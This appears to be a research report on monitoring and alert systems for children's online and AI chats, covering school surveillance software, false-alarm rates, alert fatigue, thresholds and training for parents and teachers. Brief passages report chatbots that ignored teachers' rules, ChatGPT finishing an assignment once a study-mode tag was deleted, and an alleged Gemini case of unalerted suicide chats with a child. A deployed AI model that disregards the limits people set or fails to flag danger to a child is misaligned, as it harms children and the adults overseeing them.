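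School staff can see the words that caused the alert, which a parent who gets a ChatGPT alert can't. But monitoring companies don't always have people to review the alerts. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Ten said they used AI to flag pupils' activity, but only six said they had a human review team. Twelve monitored pupils around the clock.

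The clearest figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, or about four a day. Officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, and more than 200 came from homework. Staff once called photography students to the principal's office because the software had wrongly detected nudity in their pictures. The district later adjusted its settings to reduce such mistakes.

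So the officials in Lawrence considered a little over a third of the alerts worth having. As a rough measure of precision, this is much better than the 3% for the hypothetical teacher who read 10,000 chats. But Gaggle's own reviewers had already screened these alerts, which suggests that human review before an alert doesn't guarantee few false alarms. ChatGPT's and Meta's reviewers may do better or worse, but the companies don't publish comparable figures.

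Other districts' records are harder to interpret:

| District | Period | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils, around 10% of enrolment |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 alerts, including 281 for suicide and 168 for harassment |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 alerts, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations |

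In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, the school safety programme received roughly one alert a year for every 800 pupils. In Vancouver, Washington, about one pupil in ten was the subject of an alert within a year. Differences in how troubled the children are surely can't explain all of this 80-fold gap. The districts probably differ in what they ask the software to flag and which alerts they count, so the number of alerts is a poor measure of how many children are in danger.

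Bryan and Lurye report that, in the screenshots from Vancouver, suicide accounted for over 1,000 of the flagged documents and violent threats for almost 800. They describe many of the alerts as serious, including one for an email in which a pupil threatened suicide, but many others were false alarms, such as one for an essay about the importance of consent. They don't say what proportion were false alarms.

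The 72 hospitalisations in Polk County are also hard to interpret. Florida law allows the authorities to require an involuntary mental health evaluation for anyone who poses a risk to themselves or others. About one alert in seven led to such an evaluation, so officials evidently took many alerts seriously. But the records don't show how many of the 72 cases involved real danger. A lawyer from the Southern Poverty Law Center also told Lurye that many children remember these evaluations as traumatic and damaging.

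### Help, arrests and broken confidences

Some alerts have brought children help they might not otherwise have got. A school counsellor in Vancouver told Bryan and Lurye that they received three or four alerts a month, that the district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases, and that families often hadn't known about the problem. In the Highline district near Seattle, a pupil who may have been a victim of trafficking deliberately typed messages that Gaggle would pass on to staff. The former superintendent saw this as the pupil's way of asking for help.

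Even a false alarm can be useful. Another counsellor in Vancouver said that alerts gave her a reason to meet pupils she didn't know. One pupil was called to the principal's office over a mildly violent short story. She was glad that staff were being careful, but thought it was "a bit much".

Officials in Lawrence say Gaggle's software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Gaggle has told school districts that it saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, a figure that the digital rights group EFF criticises because the company designed the measure itself. Nobody can observe what would have happened without an alert, so an alert before a suicide attempt doesn't prove that the child would otherwise have died.

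There is almost no independent evidence on this kind of monitoring. Bryan and Lurye cite a 2023 study by RAND, a research institute, which found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, and no research that had comprehensively examined its effect on youth suicide prevention. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the study, pointed out that more alerts won't improve prevention if a school has too few counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, about as much as employing one more counsellor.

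The worst outcomes mostly came from what adults did after an alert. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing people while chatting with classmates who had been teasing her. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her that same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and didn't let her parents speak to her until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Lurye quotes Gaggle's chief executive, who said he wished the adults had treated it as "a teachable moment".

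The girl's mother says the context made it clear that her daughter wasn't making a threat. A teacher who knew the girl might have concluded the same after talking to her for five minutes. But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left staff little discretion to act on what they knew.

Alerts can also reveal private information unrelated to danger. The Vancouver screenshots potentially outed at least six pupils to school officials because they had written about being gay or transgender or struggling with gender dysphoria. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. Most Durham staff had found Gaggle helpful, but the board voted to stop using it in 2023.

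Vancouver's records became public because the district accidentally gave reporters links to almost 3,500 unredacted documents that had no password protection. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, but it leaves the links open until then so that staff who get an alert on their phones at night can respond quickly.

### AI chats on school devices

Most of these records concern emails, essays and messages between pupils. Bloomberg Law's *Monitoring Students’ AI Chats Is a Booming Business* (2025) reports that companies such as GoGuardian now also sell schools software that scans pupils' conversations with chatbots.

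The largest published figures on these conversations come from Securly, another monitoring company. It examined nearly 1.2 million interactions between pupils and AI from December 2025 to February 2026 and flagged about one in 50 as a sign of possible violence, cyberbullying or self-harm (Education Week, 2026). Securly's longer count, *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days*, lists 47,429 flagged prompts, a similar rate of about 2.1 for every 100 conversations.

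That is about ten times the 0.2% base rate in the invented school, but not every flag marks a harmful chat. If only a third of the flags were useful, as in Lawrence, the rate would be about 0.7%. Securly's figures don't show what schools found when they followed up, so we can't tell from them how many flags marked harmful chats. The figures also compare the number of flagged prompts with the number of whole conversations, and the flags come only from districts that use one Securly product. Securly also has a reason to emphasise how much there is to find, because it sells monitoring.

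Deccan Chronicle's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026) reports that a family in North Carolina is suing Google because their 13-year-old daughter spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with its AI on a school laptop. The lawsuit, from November 2026, describes what can happen when school software monitors only part of what a child does. No court has ruled on the allegations.

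According to the complaint, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), the girl was exchanging thousands of messages a month with Gemini by March 2026. Her parents didn't know she had access to it, and Google sent no alert. In February she had started a separate document about her own funeral. The school's monitoring software flagged it on 17 March, more than a month later, and sent a crisis alert that allowed staff to step in. Her mother, who was away from home, logged into the school account and saw her writing a suicide note while her father intervened, and the girl survived.

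If the complaint is accurate, the school's alert may have saved her life. But the alert came about three months after she began using Gemini heavily, and something she wrote outside the chat triggered it.

### Why the two kinds of evidence don't add up to one answer

The tests of ChatGPT show missed crises because the testers knew which conversations contained one, but they weren't designed to count false alarms. School staff looked into each alert, so their records show false alarms, but nobody knows how many troubled pupils the software never flagged.

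| | Tests of ChatGPT's alerts | School records |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages missed | Some, but no reliable rate | Unknown |
| False alarms | Not measured | Almost two-thirds of alerts in Lawrence |
| What adults did after an alert | Not tested | Known for some cases |

ChatGPT and Gaggle scan different material and may have different criteria for sending an alert, so the columns can't be combined to show that alerts in general miss most crises and are mostly wrong when they come. Even if both systems are equally good at telling harmful material from harmless, ChatGPT may send few alerts, most of them right, while Gaggle sends many, most of them wrong, but misses fewer crises. The published evidence fits that explanation, but it would also fit ChatGPT being worse at detection.

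To find out, researchers would need both figures for the same system. OpenAI could publish how many alerts it sends and how many of those parents later report as mistaken. For school software, somebody would have to read a random sample of the material it didn't flag, which is slow when harm is rare. In the earlier example, 4 of the 9,485 chats the teacher let pass were harmful. A second reader who never made a mistake would have to read about 2,400 of those chats, on average, to find each one the teacher missed.

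## How to design alerts that untrained people can act on

A correct alert protects a child only if an adult acts on it, and people tend to act less on alerts that have often been wrong. Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect. Alert fatigue is the broader term for slower or weaker responses after many needless alerts. In Lawrence, officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, so staff had good reason to expect the next one to be a non-issue too.

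### How people respond to unreliable alarms

*Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) tested how 138 students responded to alarms during a demanding task when 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter when a quarter were true. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

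Matching the number of follow-ups to the number of real alerts works badly when a miss is serious. If 10 of a school's 40 alerts are real and a counsellor follows up 10 at random, the counsellor will on average reach only two or three of the children in danger. A real counsellor would do better by picking the most worrying alerts, but only if the alerts include enough detail to tell which those are.

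Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how people respond to alarms in four experiments with 256 people. When half or fewer of the alarms were true and people couldn't check them, most people ignored a significant number. When people could check an alarm against other data, they ignored far fewer. This held even when checking took more effort, though the effect depended on how much other work they had.

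The same pattern seems to occur in hospitals. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. Only 13% of the alarms about patients' condition in intensive care called for any action, and just 1% did on an ordinary ward. The researchers then estimated how long nurses outside the room took to check on the patient after a potentially critical alarm:

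| Needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 30 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min |

These times come from a statistical model. In the ward's raw figures, the median response was slightly faster after 80 or more needless alarms than after fewer than 30. But the slowest quarter of responses took at least 58 minutes after the higher number of alarms, compared with at least 18 minutes after the lower number. A parent with alert fatigue might also respond promptly to most alerts but leave one unread until the next day. The study was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients, so needless alarms may not have caused the delays.

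Doctors override most warnings about drugs. In one hospital, they overrode 92% of 7,098 such warnings (*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). Many overrides are justified, so the figure alone doesn't prove that doctors ignore warnings because they get too many. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence from the records of 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder per visit, on matters such as vaccinations, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them. But their acceptance of six new reminders didn't decline over time, which suggests that they were dealing with too many reminders at once and weren't simply getting used to them.

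People get used to security warnings. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, had 102 students install apps on their own phones for three weeks. The students saw about five warnings per weekday, and roughly a third were for apps that requested a risky permission, such as deleting photos. The researchers had told them not to install these apps. Among students whose warnings always looked the same, the share of risky apps rejected fell from 87% to 55%.

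School staff in Lawrence received about four alerts a day, so they could tire in much the same way. A parent who gets two alerts a year probably won't, but a single embarrassing false alarm may do more damage than repetition.

Not every study finds that false alarms weaken responses. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) cites driving simulations in which people complied with warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates. But the hospital evidence is mostly discouraging. Of 48 studies of alerting covered by a review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), 30 reported negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Some hospitals had deliberately disabled alarms.

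### Ignoring alerts and checking without them

Unreliable alerts can affect two separate habits, which researchers call "compliance" (acting when an alert sounds) and "reliance" (not checking when no alert sounds). A mother who leaves an alert unread has low compliance. If she stops reading chats because no alerts come, she has high reliance, which becomes complacency if she trusts the filter more than its accuracy justifies.

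*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms affect only compliance. In the study, 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. For some, an automatic aid announced when the gauge had left its safe range. One version of the aid caught every such failure but also raised 32 false alarms in 80 trials.

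Students with this version complied less, but they also relied on it less. They seem to have kept checking the gauge even when the aid was silent, and they tracked the target less accurately than students with a perfect aid. They were also worse at detecting failures than students with no aid (d′ of 2.0 versus 3.0).

False alarms could therefore make a parent slower to answer alerts but more inclined to read chats that the filter hasn't flagged, which would partly offset complacency. However, the students were in a laboratory and had to keep watching the gauge, whereas a parent who loses faith in the alerts may stop answering them and stop reading the chats too.

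If parents ignore alerts, fewer false alarms and more context should help. If they have stopped checking conversations between alerts, they need to know which harms the filter misses.

### Where to set the threshold

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the filter's threshold, but the filter will then miss more harmful conversations. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers of safety systems usually set thresholds very low to miss as few dangerous events as possible.

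Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, treat this as a question of cost. In their experiment, people could pay $5 for protection against a possible loss of $20. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, paying makes sense when the chance of the loss is above 25%, because 25% of $20 is $5. More generally, let p be the chance of harm, L the loss that acting would prevent and A the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile when

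p × L > A, or equivalently p > A ÷ L.

Suppose that missing a harmful chat is 50 times as bad as checking on a child. The system should then send an alert whenever the chance of harm is above 1 ÷ 50, or 2%, which is odds of 1 to 49. If 0.2% of chats are harmful, the odds start at 1 to 499. To justify an alert, the evidence in a chat must therefore be about ten times (499 ÷ 49) as likely to appear in a harmful chat as in a harmless one.

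The first row of the table shows the result for 10,000 chats and a filter with a d′ of 2.5, the same as the invented teacher's. In the other rows, either the penalty for a miss or the base rate is different.

| Base rate | Cost of a miss, in needless checks | Chance of harm that justifies an alert | Harmful chats flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 50 | 2% | 13 of 20 | 147 |
| 0.2% | 500 | 0.2% | 18 of 20 | 1,054 |
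| 2% | 50 | 2% | 179 of 200 | 1,035 |

So the best threshold is lower when a miss is more serious or harm is more common. The 2% in the last row matches the earlier example of a child recently in hospital for self-harm, whose filter could reasonably be much more sensitive.

This calculation assumes that somebody acts on every alert. In the first row, only about 8% of the alerts are right. If staff matched their response rate to the share of alerts that are right and chose which to follow up at random, they would reach about one of the 13 children. With the lower threshold in the second row, they would follow up fewer than 2% of the alerts and most likely reach no one. Any estimate of the harm from a false alarm should therefore include the true alerts that people later ignore because of it.

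Letting parents set the alert threshold may not solve the problem. Ugarov and colleagues asked 207 people how much they would pay for warning signals of varying quality. When the loss was unlikely, people didn't lower their offers enough as false alarms became more common. They think many people don't distinguish between false alarms and misses. Parents using a "sensitivity" slider may make the same mistake, so it would be more useful to show them roughly how many alerts a year each setting will produce and how many will be false.

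### Who pays for each mistake

When an alert system misses a harmful conversation, the child usually suffers most. A false alarm affects both parent and child. It usually leads to an awkward conversation, but it can also damage trust and lead the child to hide later chats. False alarms do the company little of this harm, but it has to pay its reviewers and can be sued if it misses a suicide, so it could prefer a higher or lower alert threshold than the family would.

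Night-time false alarms can also lead people to turn alerts off. Ugarov and colleagues note that the general alarm on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig was off so that false alarms wouldn't wake people at 3 a.m. This may have added to the death toll in the rig's 2010 blowout. A parent who mutes their phone at night after two false alarms similarly risks missing a real alert.

False alarms take up school staff's time. If each of Lawrence's 1,200 alerts took a hypothetical 20 minutes to look into, the non-issues alone would have taken more than 250 hours over ten months. False alarms also leave counsellors less time for troubled pupils who never trigger an alert.

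Acting on an alert can harm the pupil far more than the staff, as the arrest of the 13-year-old in Tennessee shows. The harm depends on the action. A counsellor's question does little harm, so weak evidence can justify it, whereas a call to the police needs much stronger evidence. A school that responds to every alert in the same way can't match its response to the strength of the evidence.

### What to put in an alert

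A graded alert separates cases that need different responses by showing how serious the danger would be, how likely it is, or both. The evidence is better for grading by seriousness. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* describes a follow-up study by Bonafide and colleagues in which nurses responded in 1.2 minutes to alarms for a potentially lethal heart rhythm and in 10.4 minutes to others. Fewer than 1% of all alarms required action, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), so people can keep responding quickly to one kind of alarm even when most of the others are needless.

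Stating the likelihood is riskier. An alert could truthfully say that about one in twelve alerts like it turns out to be serious. That might stop a parent from panicking, but the experiments on matching suggest it could also lead many parents to ignore the alert. The likelihood would probably work better alongside a specific request, such as "please check on your child tonight". The company would also need records of how earlier alerts turned out, or the stated likelihood would be a guess. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that graded alerts have proved feasible in hospitals, but only in single-site studies.

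A trained reviewer can raise precision by screening alerts before they reach parents or teachers. Suppose a reviewer looks at the 160 alerts in the first row of the threshold table and passes on 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Parents or teachers then get about 26 alerts, of which 11 are true. Precision rises from 8% to 43%, but the reviewer dismisses one or two harmful chats. This assumes the reviewer can accurately judge the chats that the filter gets wrong, which may be the hardest ones to judge. In Lawrence, most alerts were non-issues even after such a review.

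Review also takes time and lets a stranger read the child's words. For an explicit statement about suicide, the company could alert the parent at once and send the reviewer's opinion afterwards. No published study seems to have compared alerting parents before and after review for AI chats.

Context lets the adult do some of this checking. In the study by Bonafide and colleagues, nurses received text messages that contained only a room number and the word "monitor". An alert should at least show when the child sent the message, which the ChatGPT alert quoted earlier didn't, and whether the conversation is still going on. The best reason to include some of the child's words as well is that people in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues ignored far fewer alarms when they could check whether the alarms were true.

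An untrained adult also needs to know what to do next. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a hospital alert meant to help nurses identify suicidal patients. It went off for diagnoses such as depression on a patient's general problem list, even if the patient was in hospital for something else, and it didn't suggest any action. The nurses couldn't use the alert, even though they had much more training than parents have.

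Useful advice would cover whether a parent should go to the child immediately, how to begin the conversation and whom to call if the child is in danger. No study seems to have tested such advice in alerts about AI chats. The dismissible warnings in the *AI Watchdog* experiment are mildly encouraging because they improved people's choices without making them better at spotting manipulation. A parent might likewise be able to follow good instructions without knowing how to grade suicide risk.

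### When to send alerts, and whether to repeat them

A system can collect several concerns into one message, called a digest, instead of sending each alert immediately. A weekly digest delays each concern by three and a half days on average, so it suits only problems that develop slowly, such as growing dependence on a chatbot character.

Digests should reduce interruptions, and some indirect evidence suggests people would welcome them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one participant said that doctors would appreciate a single alert once all the blood tests they had ordered were back. Staff also reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's record for another purpose. A parent in a meeting may likewise dismiss a minor alert and forget about it by evening. But people can miss the most important item in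 a digest, so anything urgent should arrive separately.

Repeating alerts can make people less likely to act on them, but never repeating them, as may have happened in the ChatGPT tests, is also risky. Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance of reminders fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share that repeated an earlier reminder for the same patient.

The repeated reminders in that study mostly told clinicians something they already knew. If a child mentions suicide again on Thursday after an alert on Monday, that is new information, so the second alert should say what has changed, for example that the child has now mentioned a method. If nobody opens an urgent alert, the system could contact a second adult instead of alerting the first one again.

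Changing an alert's appearance may help people who see many of them. In the three-week experiment by Vance and colleagues, students whose warnings varied in colour, symbols and animation were still rejecting 76% of risky apps by the end, compared with 55% for students whose warnings never changed. Students also responded better after at least a day without warnings. Varying an alert's appearance doesn't make it more accurate, though, so this is a poor substitute for reducing false alarms.

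### Settings by age

Alerts should depend on the child's age. A parent may want to hear about any sexual content in a seven-year-old's chats, but for a seventeen-year-old it may be better to limit alerts to serious danger. Teenagers also have more to lose from a false alarm about a private matter.

Age settings alone may not reduce needless alerts much. The hospital in the study by Bonafide and colleagues had separate alarm profiles for adults, children and two groups of infants, yet only 1% of the alarms on the ward required action.

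Adjusting alert settings to the individual looks more promising. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, 15 people worked with standard alarm limits and another 15 with limits adjusted to the patient's condition. The second group had fewer alarms and answered a larger share of them. For chats, the initial settings could depend on the child's age, and a parent could then tell the system about a recent crisis or an eating disorder. Those added settings need an end date so that the parent doesn't keep getting crisis-level alerts long after the child has recovered.

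### What teachers ask for

Like the parents who preferred alerts to full transcripts, teachers mostly want a system that shows them where to look. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (Riahi, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports on workshops in which 27 American middle-school teachers set up their own classroom chatbots. In group interviews afterwards, the researchers asked about a possible dashboard. One teacher said that flags would be "our go-to", so they wouldn't have to check every chat. Teachers preferred summaries, with the option to open the history when the system had flagged a problem.

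One teacher also warned that parents might not want a teacher "watching what my kid's doing at all times". The teachers were mainly interested in which students were struggling, behind or off task, so their answers are only indirect evidence of what they would want in an alert about self-harm.

The study also gives teachers a reason not to rely on the rules they write for a chatbot. When the researchers compared the 27 chatbots' responses with the teachers' instructions, only 19 of the chatbots adequately followed the rules. A chatbot may still discuss a topic that the teacher has forbidden.

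*Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, March 2026) describes a dashboard the team built for instructors. After each session between a student and an AI tutor, a second AI writes a summary and lists possible risks, such as the student relying too much on direct answers. Instructors don't see the chat itself. The researchers filled the dashboard with 230 sessions from a university programming course and showed it to six instructors and eight students.

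The instructors gave it an average of 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.7 for saving time. All six agreed it was trustworthy, although the dashboard didn't let them compare a summary with the original chat. One asked for the option to see details for at-risk students, and another suggested letting students decide how much to show. Students were generally comfortable sharing summaries, but some wanted to keep their exact words, personal matters and half-formed ideas private.

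Neither study measured whether flags or summaries help anyone catch more harm. Preferences matter, because people won't keep using a system they dislike. But a teacher can like a summary that leaves out the one sentence that mattered, and have no way of knowing. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which subject experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective. A proper test would feed chats known to be harmful into the dashboard and count how many of them teachers find with summaries, with flags and with full logs.

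### How much of the conversation to show

Adults need to see some of the conversation to tell a suicide threat from a school essay about suicide. But if they see all of it, they may also learn things they don't need to know to keep the child safe, such as a crush, a friend's secret or, as in Vancouver, the child's sexuality.

A reasonable compromise is to show the flagged message, the chatbot's reply and a few of the messages before it. That would often be enough to recognise a joke, a quotation or a story. If the excerpt suggests serious danger, the adult could open more of the conversation, and the system could tell the child when they do. The teachers and the instructor who wanted details for at-risk students asked for something similar, but nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions.

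Even a short excerpt can do harm if it reaches the wrong person. If a child tells a chatbot that a parent hits them, that parent shouldn't get the alert. If a message about self-harm also reveals that the child is gay, a reviewer could remove that detail and still explain the danger. This is a strong argument for having a trained reviewer, although the reviewer would then see more than the parent does.

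A five-message excerpt can't show a gradual harm, such as a chatbot character becoming steadily more possessive. The adult would need a summary with a few dated examples from different weeks, which reveals more of the child's life than a single excerpt. That is easy to justify for a seven-year-old, but with a sixteen-year-old it would be fairer to agree in advance on which patterns will lead to a summary, and to let the teenager read it before the adult does unless there is immediate danger.

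## Which oversight tasks parents and teachers can do

Oversight consists of several tasks, and an untrained adult may be good at one and very bad at another. A parent who gets an alert with a short excerpt only has to read a few messages and make one decision. This is much easier than watching every chat, and the parent already knows the child and can check on them in person.

| Task | What it demands | How well an untrained adult can do it | Strength of the evidence |
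|---|---|---|---|
| Watching chats live | Unbroken attention and fast reading | Poorly, except during a young child's short chats | Moderate, but mostly from radar, driving and similar tasks |
| Reading a sample of transcripts | Time, and a clear idea of what to look for | Fairly well for common problems, poorly for rare ones | Weak |
| Checking a flagged passage in context | A few minutes and some knowledge of the child | Fairly well for explicit dangers | Moderate, but indirect |
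| Asking the child directly | Calm, and readiness to hear the answer | Probably well | Strong that asking is safe, weak on what parents achieve by it |
| Setting limits on use | Rules the adult can enforce | Well for young children, less well for teenagers | Mixed |
| Calling in professionals | Knowing whom to call | Well, if help is available | Mixed on whether training increases referrals, weak on whether children benefit |
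| Reporting product failures | A screenshot and a few minutes | Well | Almost none |

### Reading chats for a reason

Research on attention suggests that continuous live monitoring is unlikely to work. Harmful messages are rare, adults' attention lapses, and a busy chat can produce text faster than an adult can read it. Sitting with a seven-year-old for ten minutes is more feasible because the chat is short and the parent can join in instead of just watching.

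Parents can find common problems by reading a sample of a child's chats, but they will probably miss rare ones. Suppose a parent picks ten chats at random. If a chatbot character is possessive in 30% of its chats, the chance that at least one of the ten shows it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If one chat in 500 mentions suicide, the chance that the sample includes such a chat is only about 2%, so ten harmless chats are almost no evidence that the child is safe. The parent also has to recognise the problem, and the participants in the *AI Watchdog* experiment flagged only 4% of the flattering messages. Giving the parent a specific question, such as whether the chatbot ever disagrees with the child, would probably help.

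A flagged passage is easier to judge because the reader knows what the concern is. The online workers who judged suicide risk from forum posts were in a similar position and had a hit rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 37%. If a third of a school's suicide alerts are right and a teacher judges them as well as those workers did, an alert the teacher dismisses still has about a 9% chance of being right. A short conversation takes so little effort that it makes sense to have one even when an alert looks like a mistake.

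### Asking about suicide

Studies have not found that asking about suicide puts the idea into a child's head, though many adults fear it will. *What's the harm in asking?* pooled eight studies that compared people who had been asked about suicide or self-harm with people who hadn't. Asking had no statistically significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, self-harm or distress, though more good trials are needed, according to the review. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, a meta-analysis of 13 articles, also found no significant harm.

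Asking about suicidal thoughts may even help a little. In *The benefits and risks of asking research participants*, these thoughts decreased after people were asked about them, nearly twice as much in adolescents as in adults. However, people who feel very bad when they join a study often feel somewhat better later anyway, so asking may not have caused the decrease.

The newest study, *Asking preadolescents about suicide* (2026), followed younger children, 192 of them aged 8 to 12, for a year. Those who had already experienced suicidal thoughts or behaviour got screening questions weekly, and the others got them monthly. The researchers found no evidence that repeated questions increased suicidal thoughts in either group.

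In these studies, researchers asked the questions, and the younger children answered by text message or email. A parent asking face to face may get a less honest answer. *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training* (von Spreckelsen, Waslam and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of Dutch people with suicidal thoughts don't talk about them, and that worries about confidentiality are a major barrier for young people. Asking will therefore miss some children, and nobody seems to have measured how many when a parent asks. A "no" is reassuring, but it isn't enough to rule out a problem if the child has stopped eating or sleeping.

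How the parent responds to a "yes" matters at least as much. *Parent Education for Responding to and Supporting Youth with Suicidal Thoughts (PERSYST)* cites Australian research in which young people rated their parents' responses to disclosures of suicidal thoughts as the least helpful of any support outside professional services. Parents evidently can ask safely, but many need help with what to say next.

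### What suicide-prevention training adds

Gatekeeper training teaches people who aren't clinicians to recognise warning signs of suicide, ask about them and guide the person towards help. In *Teachers as Gatekeepers in Adolescent Suicide Prevention* (2026), only 58% of teachers recognised self-harm as a risk factor for suicide, so this training has a lot to cover.

The most encouraging results come from Chen, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Teacher Gatekeeper Skills for Suicide*. They randomly assigned 84 Chinese schools to an eight-session course with role-play or to a waiting list, with about 2,000 class teachers in each group. The teachers then reported what they had done over the next 12 months:

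| | Trained teachers | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Students identified as at risk | 2,096 | 1,335 |
| Share of those students the teacher talked to | 37% | 22% |
| Share referred to professional help | 20% | 12% |

Trained teachers made about 420 referrals, compared with about 160 in the other group, but nobody checked which students were actually at risk. The training may have made teachers better at telling who needed help (a higher d′) or more willing to flag anyone (a lower criterion). Either would be useful if the next step is only a conversation. More worryingly, even trained teachers hadn't talked to 63% of the students they had identified. After a year, most of the gains in knowledge and confidence had shrunk by about half.

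Other studies found less change in behaviour. *School-based gatekeeper training programmes in enhancing gatekeepers' cognitions and behaviours* reviewed 14 studies, and knowledge improved in all 13 that measured it. But in a one-year randomised trial with 342 school staff, training had almost no overall effect on how often they asked students about suicide or referred them. *Effects of gatekeeper trainings from the Austrian national suicide prevention program* found lasting gains in knowledge but only a small increase in action. *Evaluation of a Suicide Prevention Program* (Bockhoff, Ellermeier and Bruder, 2022), however, found that trained staff in German schools had more conversations with students in need.

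Training that leads to more conversations may not reduce suicide attempts. Wasserman, Hoven and colleagues (2015), in *School-based suicide prevention programmes*, randomly assigned 168 European schools to train their staff, teach pupils about mental health, have professionals screen pupils, or act as a comparison group. A year later, 0.70% of pupils who were taught about mental health had attempted suicide, compared with 1.51% in the comparison schools. The researchers reported no such reduction from staff training or screening. A school that can afford only one programme might therefore do better to teach pupils than to train staff.

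For parents, the best evidence comes from *Randomised controlled trial of a web‐based mental health, self‐harm and suicide gatekeeper* (Calear, McCallum and colleagues, 2026), in which half of 509 Australian parents got access to an online course that takes about two hours. Those parents became more confident about recognising and responding to suicide risk than parents on a waiting list, but the difference was no longer statistically significant 12 weeks later. The trained parents' average score rose from 31.9 out of 50 to 36.5 after the course and 37.5 at follow-up, but the waiting group's score also rose, from 29.4 to 33.2.

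The course raised how much parents thought they knew more than it raised their scores on factual questions. The gain in perceived knowledge lasted 12 weeks, but by then the gain on factual questions about suicide was no longer significant. The trial didn't include observations of parents talking to children, so it can't show whether the course made parents better at those conversations.

Getting parents to take a course may be harder than writing a good one. Everyone in this trial had volunteered, and most had a child with a history of mental health problems, yet only 25% of those offered the course finished it and 45% never started. In the Dutch evaluation by von Spreckelsen and colleagues, about 40% of family members, friends and other informal helpers dropped out of a one-hour course, compared with 15% of professionals. If a school sent every family a link, an even smaller share would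 probably finish.

Chen and colleagues recommend a refresher after six months. But a parent could get an alert two years after taking a course, so a few clear instructions in the alert might be more useful than a longer course.

### Talking, setting limits and reporting faults

Researchers call the ways parents manage children's media use "parental mediation". *Parental mediation profiles across six European countries* (2026) describes four: making rules, talking about what the child does online, using media together, and checking up on the child. Most of the evidence on these methods is about social media rather than chatbots.

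The evidence slightly favours talking with children over setting rules. In the studies that *Parental mediation and the use of social networks* (2025) reviewed, active discussion tended to go with less cyberbullying. Some studies linked rules to less bullying, others found no link, and one found that children with stricter rules had more contact with strangers.

Parents may make stricter rules because a child is already in trouble, which would make the rules look harmful. Parents who do one kind of mediation also tend to do the others, so their effects are hard to separate. Geurts, Vossen and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Within-Family Effects of Restrictive Mediation Practices*, note that much remains unknown about whether restriction prevents problematic social media use.

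Parents could talk with their children about AI more than they do. Berkane and colleagues cite a study in which only about a fifth of parents had discussed appropriate AI use with their child in the previous six months. It would help to discuss what will happen if an alert arrives, because a teenager who has agreed to the plan may be less likely to feel ambushed by the parent's question.

Limits work best when they are simple and the software enforces them. Zgambo and colleagues (2025) report that training parents in digital safety has reduced children's screen time, but there is little evidence that it reduces most other risks. ChatGPT's quiet hours are a simple limit that the software enforces. Study Hours, which starts new chats in a tutoring mode, is much weaker. When testers at Common Sense Media deleted "@study" from a message, ChatGPT did the whole assignment. A teenager can get around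 both quiet hours and Study Hours by using a second account.

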